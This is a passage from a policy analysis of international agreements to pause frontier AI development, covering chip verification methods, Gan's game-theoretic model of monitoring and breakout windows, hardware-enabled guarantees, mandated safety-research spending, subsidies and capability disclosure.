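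Two longer reports assess how soon the methods could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) was written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND working paper.

| Method | How soon it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting declared chips and installing cameras | At once (Scher and Thiergart) | Needs access to the buildings and many inspectors |
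| Tracking new chips from the factory | Feasible now (Koopmanschap and Barten) | Smugglers can divert chips in transit |
| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews | With little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | Depends on how loyal the staff are to the cheat |
| Devices attached to networks and power lines | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) | Nobody has tested them against a determined state |
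| Secure processors added to existing chips | One version in under two years (Scher and Thiergart) | Owners may tamper with them |
| New security features inside AI chips | Several years (Harack and colleagues) | Rivals cannot fully inspect a finished chip without destroying it |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), which had American and Chinese contributors, still described verification mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

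Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another MIRI draft, sets a cruder check by requiring governments to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot establish. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same fallback. Switching chips off would enforce a pause, but it would also stop any safety research running on them. If a pause is meant to free computing power for safety, inspectors must distinguish safety research from capability research while the chips are running, and their methods for doing so are among the least developed.

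The public commitments between Washington and Beijing are much looser than any of this. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Harack and colleagues expect rules for AI weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work.

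### The objection that inspection exposes secrets

Inspections that reassure a rival can also give it an advantage. An inspector who reads a project's training code could pass its best ideas to the rival, and inspecting a data centre could reveal military or intelligence work. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman (2020) that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

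Harack and colleagues propose a way to check the data without showing it to anyone:

1. While a job runs, hardware in the data centre produces a short code from the data and program involved. The code, known as a cryptographic commitment, does not reveal the data, but it lets the project prove later that it has handed over the same data.
2. The project sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and guard together.
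3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the code, and then test whether the job complied with the rules.
4. Only the test results leave the building.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the codes. New network equipment could produce them instead, using older, simpler chips that the rivals could manufacture together.

This is reasonable in principle, but no such neutral data centre exists, and each side would have to trust it with its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart warn that the security features of existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Until better tools exist, they suggest relying on physical access instead of technology, which makes the secrecy problem worse. Governments could reduce that problem somewhat by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, as Harack and colleagues advise.

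### Gan's agreement game

There is also a limit to what governments will pay for monitoring. Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower, that are considering a 36-month pause. Each values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of the control if both pause or both race. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do.

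If both pause, each country therefore expects 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If one country breaks out and the other does not respond, the country that broke out gets full control and expects 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The other two payoffs are calculated the same way.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

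This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0.

If a country cheats under monitoring, inspectors find evidence at random times, at an average rate of m findings a month. If a finding comes within the response window of w months, the other country restarts, because waiting would bring it only 0.6, and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0. If no finding comes in time, the cheating country gets 3.2.

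The chance that inspectors find nothing within the window is e^(−mw). A country that cheats is sure of at least 1.0 and has that chance of getting another 2.2, so it expects 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw). It will comply if this is no more than the 2.5 it gets by pausing:

2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, so mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

Gan calls 0.383 the temptation to break out. To deter cheating, monitoring must produce at least 0.383/w findings a month, where w is the number of months the follower would need to catch up. At the start of the pause w is 12, so the minimum rate is 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings a month.

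Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. A country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept at most 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average.

An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the countries will pay for. If they have w months to respond to cheating, the monitoring needed is 0.383/w, and the most they will pay for is 1.5/27. The two are equal at w = 6.89, so the countries need at least 6.89 months to respond. Even then, both countries racing remains an equilibrium, so an agreement is not guaranteed.

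At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that works has a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time. This is enough to deter the follower, because it would lose a lot if it were caught cheating. But if the follower miscalculated and cheated anyway, it would have a 68% chance of succeeding. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching it in time would need a discovery rate of about 0.19 a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

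Gan's monitoring cost leaves out the loss of secrets. If accepting inspections also exposed secrets worth 0.3 to each country, the most each would spend on monitoring would fall to 1.2, and the window for answering cheating would have to be at least 8.6 months instead of 6.89. Whether an agreement is possible could therefore depend on the methods used to protect secrets.

### Why the window shrinks

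The capability gap doesn't change while both countries comply, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore has more computing power and catches up sooner. In Gan's model, research capacity quadruples over two years, but the follower's catch-up time falls only by about half. This is because much of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas, and more chips don't make those ideas spread faster.

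| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The time left to answer cheating falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries would no longer choose to cooperate. By month 24, monitoring that deters cheating would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it gets by racing.

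If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough for cooperation, which could last until month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart at month 36 would come before a breakout could succeed, so the game would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the window would have to be 13.79 months, but it is only 12 months at the start, so the countries would never agree to pause.

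Delays in responding also shorten cooperation. If a country took one month to restart after finding cheating, cooperation would end at month 14.8, and if it took two, at month 10.9. A government that agreed in advance who could order a restart, and kept the necessary staff and facilities ready, might therefore extend cooperation by several months. Faster growth in computing power has a similar effect. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would also end at month 10.9.

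A treaty that is adequate when it takes effect can therefore become inadequate later, even if nobody breaks it. Suppose inspectors must detect cheating within a year, and the follower starts cheating at month 12. If they detect it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower has already overtaken the leader, 8.61 months after it started cheating. Gan suggests tightening the deadline over time or scheduling an earlier restart. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research would also help, by making cooperation more valuable.

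A limit on new chips would address the cause of the shrinking window for responding to cheating. In Gan's equations, the window shrinks only because research capacity grows, so it would stay the same length if both countries froze their computing power. Some treaty proposals include caps on chip production. These caps would be hard to negotiate because ordinary customers use the same chips, but they would make the rest of the agreement much easier to monitor.

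### Rivals that are nearly equal

Gan's follower catches up slowly because it relies mostly on the leader's ideas. If a follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it makes up a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring this follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much at Gan's original price, but they could start an agreement at half the price.

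If the two countries have equal capabilities, one that cheats takes the lead immediately. The other then has time to respond only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan finds that the countries never reach an agreement if a six-month lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, cooperation can last until month 22.8.

This is discouraging for agreements among American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. They would not have long to respond to cheating, so they would need cheap and fast monitoring. But domestic inspectors have legal powers that foreign inspectors lack, and their findings would not reveal secrets to another country.

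### How far to trust the dates

The finding that the window shrinks is fairly robust, because more computing power makes a secret project faster under a wide range of assumptions. The dates are much less reliable. Gan chose illustrative values for the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring, without evidence for them, and fixed the leader's own response window at 12 months for the main result. If that window also shrank as computing power grew, and a 12-month advance by the leader would be decisive, cooperation would end at month 12.4. Small changes in the stakes also move the date. If the leader expected 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the date would move to month 10.8.

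It is also uncertain what counts as a decisive breakout. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower passes it. But in the simulation, the follower doesn't finish the takeoff first even if it cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months. After the restart, the leader does research so much faster that it overtakes the follower and finishes at month 39.6. A breakout therefore threatens the leader only if the follower can use a temporary advantage, for example in a cyberattack or a war. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains much less by cheating than in the game.

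Another problem is that the game assumes lower catastrophe probabilities than Gan's simulation. If a race carries the simulated 80% risk, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than restart and join the race. The follower knows this, so monitoring does not deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the countries stop being willing to pay for monitoring at month 10.4. When Gan uses the lower estimate of 25% for a single project, the threat works immediately, but avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1. Such an agreement therefore depends on a race being dangerous enough to be worth avoiding, but not so dangerous that the leader would refuse to resume it.

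Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms or find evidence that each side interpreted differently, and a government might restart a race by mistake. But the countries in the model decide only once, while real governments would meet repeatedly and so have more reason to keep a good reputation.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

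Hardware could make monitoring faster, or it could be designed to prevent cheating altogether. Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare the two approaches in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Their proposed device is a secure processor beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. In a verification-based agreement, the processor proves to other countries what the chip has been doing. In a ruleset-based agreement, it blocks forbidden jobs, such as training above a certain size without a safety test, and all or most participating governments must sign any change to the rules.

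It might seem obvious that refusing is better than reporting. Aarne and Petrie instead compare the agreements by asking how much the first country to defect would improve its chances of winning the race. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing, or of a catastrophe, at 0. If winning is worth W, a race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the first defector wins with probability q, then defecting does not pay as long as

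W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

With W at 1.5 and p at 10%, the agreement is stable if q is below 0.74, because a country that defected first would need about a three-in-four chance of winning to make the gamble worthwhile. If the other side notices quickly, q should be close to one half, which is below that limit. But the limit is sensitive to how much a country values winning, and drops to 0.56 if W is 2.

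By this test, the verification-based agreement usually does better. Each country still controls its own chips, so it can respond as soon as it discovers cheating. Under a ruleset, a country might secretly unlock its chips while its rivals' chips were still locked. The rivals would need time to unlock theirs, and the cheating country could use that time to build a lead. In Gan's terms, the locks delay the response. If unlocking took two months and nothing else changed, the agreement would last until month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

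Rulesets make a sudden collapse less likely because they stop a government from abandoning the agreement overnight. Under a verification-based agreement, every country keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, and could use them all in a dangerous race if the agreement failed. Aarne and Petrie would also favour a ruleset if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, since even immediate detection would then be too late, but they do not find this plausible at present.

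Their calculation probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. They acknowledge that most states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on q would fall from 0.74 to 0.68, because the defector would lose less if its gamble failed. The comparison between the two kinds of agreement would not change, since it depends on how quickly the other side can respond.

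### The objection that a determined state will cheat anyway

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject international AI agreements entirely in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that China would sign an agreement intending to break it, while American courts would make American companies comply. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They also argue that AI is impossible to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no visible change in anyone's inventory.

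The last point is a good argument against a treaty on how people use AI, but a weaker one against a limit on training, which takes large numbers of chips running for a long time. Still, Dodge and Hochberg do have evidence that governments struggle to control chips. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. A treaty that relied on chip counts would face the same smuggling, although China would have agreed to help stop it instead of benefiting from it.

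The Treaty of Versailles supports a different conclusion from the one they draw. They acknowledge that the other parties knew about the German violations but lacked the will to respond, so better inspections would not have saved the treaty. Likewise, in Gan's game, a finding of cheating deters nobody unless the country that receives it is prepared to restart. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles helped make it possible.

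An agreement can deter cheating by making it unprofitable, even if cheating remains possible. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery is enough at the start. But if a country valued an unanswered breakout at more than about 3.9 instead of the example's 3.2, with the other payoffs unchanged, the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than either country would pay, even on the first day. If Dodge and Hochberg are right about how much Beijing wants supremacy, their conclusion follows. They infer Beijing's ambitions from China's record and stated aims. This evidence is relevant, but it does not show how China's leaders would weigh supremacy against a serious risk of catastrophe.

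Their alternative is for the United States to go as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and expertise. Denial could also be combined with an agreement. Gan calculates that slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and that halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower would lengthen that time to 14.9 months. Export controls and better security would therefore give the leader more time to respond to cheating, making a pause safer for it to accept.

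## Required spending on safety research

An agreement could require every project to invest in safety, which a pause alone does not do. A careful project would then fall less far behind by investing, and its managers would no longer have to defend a cost that competitors avoid.

The parties could require each project to devote a minimum share of its research budget, computing power or profits to safety research, or each side could match the other's safety programme. They could also require a result instead of a level of spending, such as an estimated risk below an agreed ceiling.

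### The one-third proposals

In October 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened Chinese and Western researchers for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023). In their statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they asked leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

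Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others made a similar demand in a paper published on 24 October 2023, a week before the AI safety summit in Britain. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that they wanted companies and governments to spend at least one third of their AI research funding on safety and ethical use. This category is broader than the Dialogue's because "ethical use" could include work on bias or privacy, which may be worth doing but does little to prevent a catastrophe.

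The proposal to spend one third of a research budget on safety would make safety spending 50% as large as the rest of the budget. This is within the middle range of opinion that Dafoe described in 2018, in which safety costs 10 to 100% as much as developing the system. If safety costs more than developing the system, as pessimists believe, one third is too little.

OpenAI made a narrower promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The pledge excluded chips acquired later. If a company's stock of chips doubles every six months, 20% of today's stock is only 1.25% of the stock it will have in two years. A treaty would therefore have to apply its percentage to the computing power a project has each year.

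### What developers spend now

Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers only one week and, as Gan notes, relies on best-effort labels.

Anthropic would have to multiply that share by more than five to reach one third. The cost can be roughly estimated from its stock-market filing, which Gan summarises. The company spent 5.56 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research took exactly 73% of the second-quarter spending, 6% of that research spending would be about 240 million dollars a quarter, and one third would be about 1.35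 billion.

The 6% figure probably understates Anthropic's safety effort. The company says safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Fifty people studying how a model reasons may use fewer chips than five people running a large training experiment.

Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. These estimates do not separate safety work from capability work.

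Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected the titles of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and used a language model to sort them into safety, capabilities and other topics. It warns against comparing the companies directly, because an entry in DeepMind's index of papers is not equivalent to a post on the front page of a competitor's website. It is also hard to judge the size of a project from its title. And companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research secret, so safety's share of their publications is likely to overstate its share of their research.

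### Who gives up the resources

Profits would be a poor basis for the spending requirement. A company that spends all its revenue on salaries and rented computing power reports no profit, so it would owe nothing during the race, when safety research matters most. A state project has no profits. A charge on chips would be harder to avoid. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones raised the idea of funding safety research through a tax on GPUs, the main type of AI chip. Research budgets are a better basis than profits, but salaries and prices differ between countries, and a company can move costs from one subsidiary to another. Computing power is probably the easiest basis to compare.

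Requiring a minimum share of safety research also takes resources from other work. In Gan's model, a project at full speed uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and 50% for capability research, so safety's share of all research is 5/55, or about 9%. Requiring that share to be at least one-third would raise safety research to about 18% of all computing power. If the increase came from capability research, Gan's formulas imply that safety knowledge would grow 46% faster and that the takeoff would last 19.8 months instead of 18.

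That is a modest delay, but rivals would not share it equally. If both sides made the same cut and their research responded to it in the same way, the leader would at first slow down by about 14%, but the follower, which relies mostly on the leader's ideas, would slow down by only about 3%. A leader might therefore reasonably refuse a floor that is the same for both sides.

A project can avoid this loss by taking the computing power from its customers. Gan calculates that this could raise safety research to 14.8% without delaying any new capability. Customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and the probability of catastrophe for a single project would fall from 75% to 58%. It would fall to 51% if the project did most of the extra safety research early, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. The best schedule Gan found starts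 with more than a third of all computing power in safety research and returns to 5% by the middle of the capability scale. A treaty that requires the same percentage every year is therefore less effective than it could be.

To avoid falling behind, a company in a race would probably take computing power for safety research from its customers rather than from capability research, although this would reduce its revenue for buying chips, an effect Gan's model leaves out. Taking it from capability research may be better for society. Gan finds that it is better when capability research uses more than about 64% of a project's computing power, with the model's other assumptions unchanged. Anthropic may be above that level, although its 73% figure includes free users and some safety work. A treaty that specifies only the amount of safety research would let the company choose where the computing power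 comes from.

### What counts as safety research

If a treaty required projects to spend one third of their research budgets on safety, a project spending 6% could comply without changing any experiments, by relabelling 29% of its other research as safety research. Some of the new labels would be defensible. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Research on how to supervise AI agents helps a company catch dangerous behaviour and sell agents that work unattended.

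Auditors would also need accounts of computing power by workload, which do not yet exist. Anthropic runs its computing power as a single pool and, according to the filing that Gan quotes, assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". In September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, independent auditors and oversight by a board committee. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of computing power for safety research.

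*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes several measures that an audit could combine, including the distribution of computing power, the number of researchers and how they spend their time. Combining them would make cheating harder, because a project that had relabelled a large training run as safety research would report a lot of safety computing but very few safety researchers. The paper also suggests that companies could report some figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect secrets but could not show whether a particular company had met its floor.

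Inspectors would need access to the underlying records. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, so that they can monitor figures such as the division of computing power. This would be a useful trial of the kind of audit a treaty needs, although a treaty would have to impose evaluators on projects that, unlike Anthropic, had not invited them.

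Requiring projects to publish their safety research could deter some relabelling of capability work as safety research. The AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum share of computing power for transparent safety research. If a project had to show outsiders everything it counted towards this minimum, it would have good reason not to count its most valuable capability work. But it would also have a reason to leave out real safety research that might help a competitor.

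The overlap between safety and capability also affects how high the floor should be. Gan considers a regulator that has to set a rule before it knows how safety research works. In the main case, this uncertainty can raise the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with a fully informed choice. Learning whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate that increase, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. When safety work advances capability, the floor causes less delay, so the regulator could set a higher one.

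Even money that is really spent on safety research may achieve little. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) observes that it is hard to predict which research will succeed, and that funders should therefore often support ambitious projects that will probably fail. A minimum spending requirement leaves room for such projects, but the parties cannot use it to judge whether anyone is safer.

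### Requiring a result instead

A duty of result requires developers to make their systems safe. A developer might have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to train or release. Alternatively, the government might set a maximum level of risk, and independent assessors would estimate the risk from each project. The International Dialogues moved in this direction after the one-third proposal. According to a summary in AGORA, an online database of AI policy documents, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for a safety assurance framework, independent audits and research on verifying safety claims.

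A project cannot meet a duty to show that its system is safe by relabelling other work as safety research, and if it finds a cheap way to make the system safe, it keeps the savings. In a worked example, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that requiring safety cases, with a government limit on risk, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

The difficulty is that nobody can measure the risk. Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models in February 2026, and METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed its section on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and too little detail. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's summary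 of the survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Anthropic has also since raised its overall assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the first assessment overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on the models. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but under a treaty with a limit at "very low", it would have broken the rule for months without knowing it.

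A rival government would find such estimates even harder to accept. Anthropic gave METR internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. China and the United States would each have to take risk estimates from the other's companies largely on trust.

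A ceiling on risk can also do harm if only one side observes it. In the simulation behind Gan's agreement game, a ceiling on the monthly danger lowers the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But if the follower keeps racing, and the first project to finish ends the danger from both, the global probability rises from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when systems are most dangerous, so the follower can catch up and develop equally dangerous systems without restraint. Reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety research spreads the delay over the whole period.

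Requiring a set amount of resources for safety research looks more workable for a first agreement between rivals than requiring a particular safety result, because inspectors can at least count chips and people. Requiring a result suits a government supervising its own companies, since it can demand documents and punish false statements. An international treaty could use both, with minimum safety spending from the start and a required safety case before any project resumes capability work.

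### Matching the other side's safety research

Gan also considers a pause in which two countries stop capability research and commit to equal amounts of safety research. The follower, which otherwise gains safety knowledge more slowly, then does as much safety research as the leader for as long as both comply. Over a 36-month pause, the simulated probability of catastrophe falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, a 32% reduction before rounding.

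The agreement game in the previous section uses a higher, assumed risk of 10% when both countries pause. Applying the same 32% cut to it gives 6.8%, so each country's payoff from pausing becomes

(1 − 0.068) × 3 − 0.2 = 2.596,

or about 2.6 instead of 2.5. An unanswered breakout still brings 3.2 and a race 1.0.

This helps in two ways. Cheating becomes less attractive compared with complying, so the temptation to break out falls from 0.383 to ln(2.2/1.596) = 0.321. Each country also gains more from the agreement, so the maximum rate of findings it will fund rises from 0.0556 to 1.596/27 = 0.0591 a month. Dividing the temptation by this rate gives the shortest response window that can support cooperation, which falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months with Gan's unrounded figures. The actual window shrinks as fast as before, but it now falls below this minimum at month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Each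 further percentage point off the cooperative risk delays that point by about two months.

The result depends on the duty ending when the agreement does. Gan assumes that after a breakout the follower returns to its own, weaker safety programme, so the extra research makes only the pause safer. The last column of the table shows what Gan's formulas give if the extra research also cuts the danger of a breakout and of a race by 32%.

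| | No matching | Matching that lapses with the agreement | Matching that also makes racing safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if both pause | 10% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Payoff if both pause | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Payoff from an unanswered breakout | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Payoff from a race | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Window needed (months) | 6.89 | 5.44 | 12.6 |
| Cooperation possible until | month 18.9 | month 25.5 | never |

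In the last case, the countries would need a window of 12.6 months, but they start with only 12. Safer racing makes cheating more rewarding and the agreement's collapse less frightening. The same formulas imply that matching stops lengthening the agreement once about 27% of the risk reduction carries over to breakouts and races.

This is a serious weakness, because researchers would keep most of what they had learned after a treaty ended, even if the parties stopped joint work and withdrew each other's access to testing facilities. Safety research is still worth doing, since a safer race is good in itself. But the additional seven months are therefore close to a best case, and the parties should not count on safety research to keep the agreement in force.

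Checking the safety programmes would also add to the cost of monitoring. Gan finds that matching would still extend the agreement if the price of monitoring rose by up to 27%, from 27 to 34.2 per unit. The increase may be small if the inspectors who verify the pause can check the safety research on the same visits, but it may exceed 27% if they have to examine each experiment to decide whether it is really safety research.

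### Subsidies for careful projects

Governments could make safety research more affordable instead of requiring it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. If there is a disaster, every competitor suffers a loss and nobody receives the prize.

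More performance may make a system harder to keep safe, and a parameter θ measures how much. Suppose a project doubles its spending on both safety and performance. In the model, the odds that it avoids a disaster are multiplied by

2^(α − θβ),

where α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power. If both are 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds are multiplied by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84. A project with a 75% chance of avoiding disaster would drop to about 72%, although it had doubled its safety spending and kept the same share for safety. With θ at 0.5 the odds would improve. Jensen and colleagues find that when competitors are identical, cheaper computing power for all of them makes the world safer only if θ is below α/β. The formula is also a warning about spending floors, because a fixed percentage may buy less and less safety as budgets grow.

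In the model, subsidizing just one competitor's computing power can bring the probability of disaster close to zero if the subsidy is large enough. Its rivals then have almost no chance of catching up, so it can stop worrying about performance and use the cheap computing power for safety. This result assumes that competitors value better performance only as a way to win. Smaller subsidies can make disaster more likely.

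Jensen and colleagues call a competitor careful if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. A subsidy does more good if it goes to the more careful project than to its rival when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is far cheaper than the careful project thinks it is. If the careful project is only somewhat more careful, subsidising it often lowers overall safety. The reason to favour the careful project also no longer holds when every competitor can cause a disaster.

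They explain that it can similarly be safer to subsidise a reckless project than a rival that is careful because it has more to lose from a disaster. If the careful project receives the subsidy, the reckless one cuts corners to keep up, and the careful project may be unable to make up for the added danger. If the reckless project receives it, it gains a lead and is under less pressure to cut corners, while the careful project does not sacrifice much safety to compete. However, subsidising the reckless project would be very hard to defend in public and would reward a reputation for recklessness.

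Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically at many settings instead of proving them, and nobody knows the real value of θ. Their subsidy discounts all computing power, which the project can use as it likes. They suggest further work on contracts in which a project gets the discount only if it commits to a certain level of safety. A discount on safety research alone would not solve the problem, because a project that already spends 6% on safety could use the subsidy for that work and move its own chips to capability research. The subsidy would have to cover only safety research beyond what the project already does, so auditors would again have to decide what counts as safety research.

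## Disclosing how far each project has got

How much a project invests in safety depends partly on what it believes about its rivals. A company that thinks a competitor is one month behind will hesitate to spend three months on testing, even if the competitor is really a year behind. A treaty could replace such guesses with facts by requiring each project to disclose how capable its best systems are.

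Projects could also disclose their safety methods and any incidents in which their systems caused or nearly caused harm. Those disclosures help others directly, because anyone can copy a good method or avoid a known accident. Publishing a capability level affects safety only through how rivals react, and the formal models disagree about whether that reaction is likely to be good or bad.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

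Armstrong and colleagues solved their 2013 model for three states of knowledge. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level. When each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more precautions. In a race between two teams, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), where e is enmity. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 1, cutting the lead from 0.6 to 0.05 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.05.

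Suppose enmity and the leader's capability are both 1. If the leader knows nothing about its rival, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a treaty reveals that the rival's capability is 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. If the rival's capability turns out to be 0.95, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 95%.

When the rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the gains and losses in safety from disclosure cancel out, and the leader's safety level averages 0.5 either way. When capabilities can differ more widely, disclosure can lower the leader's average safety level. A leader with a capability of 2 that knows only its own strength takes full precautions. Learning that its rival is far behind can't make it any safer, but learning that its rival is at 1.9 cuts its safety level to 0.1.

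The paper's formulas give these catastrophe probabilities for two teams, where µ is the highest capability a team can have:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 1 | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 78% | 8% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 67% | 16% |

Disclosure lowers the risk in the third column. Halving enmity doubles the safety of a leader that knows the size of its lead, but raises the safety of a leader that knows only its own capability by just a third. In the last column, disclosure raises the risk. If capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners, so a disaster requires both teams to be weak. If capabilities are public, any two teams close in capability will cut corners, however strong they are.

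In every column, risk is lowest when no company knows how far any project has got, including its own. A treaty can't create that ignorance, because companies test their own models. It can only keep each company's knowledge private or make it public, and in the 2013 model neither is safer in all cases.

### When small leads decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the 2013 model. A state whose performance (its capability minus its safety level) is higher by d wins with probability

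1/(1 + exp(−kd)),

where k (the paper writes m) is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance determines who wins. If k is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when k is 5 and 73% when k is 10. As k grows without limit, the smallest lead wins for certain, as in the 2013 model.

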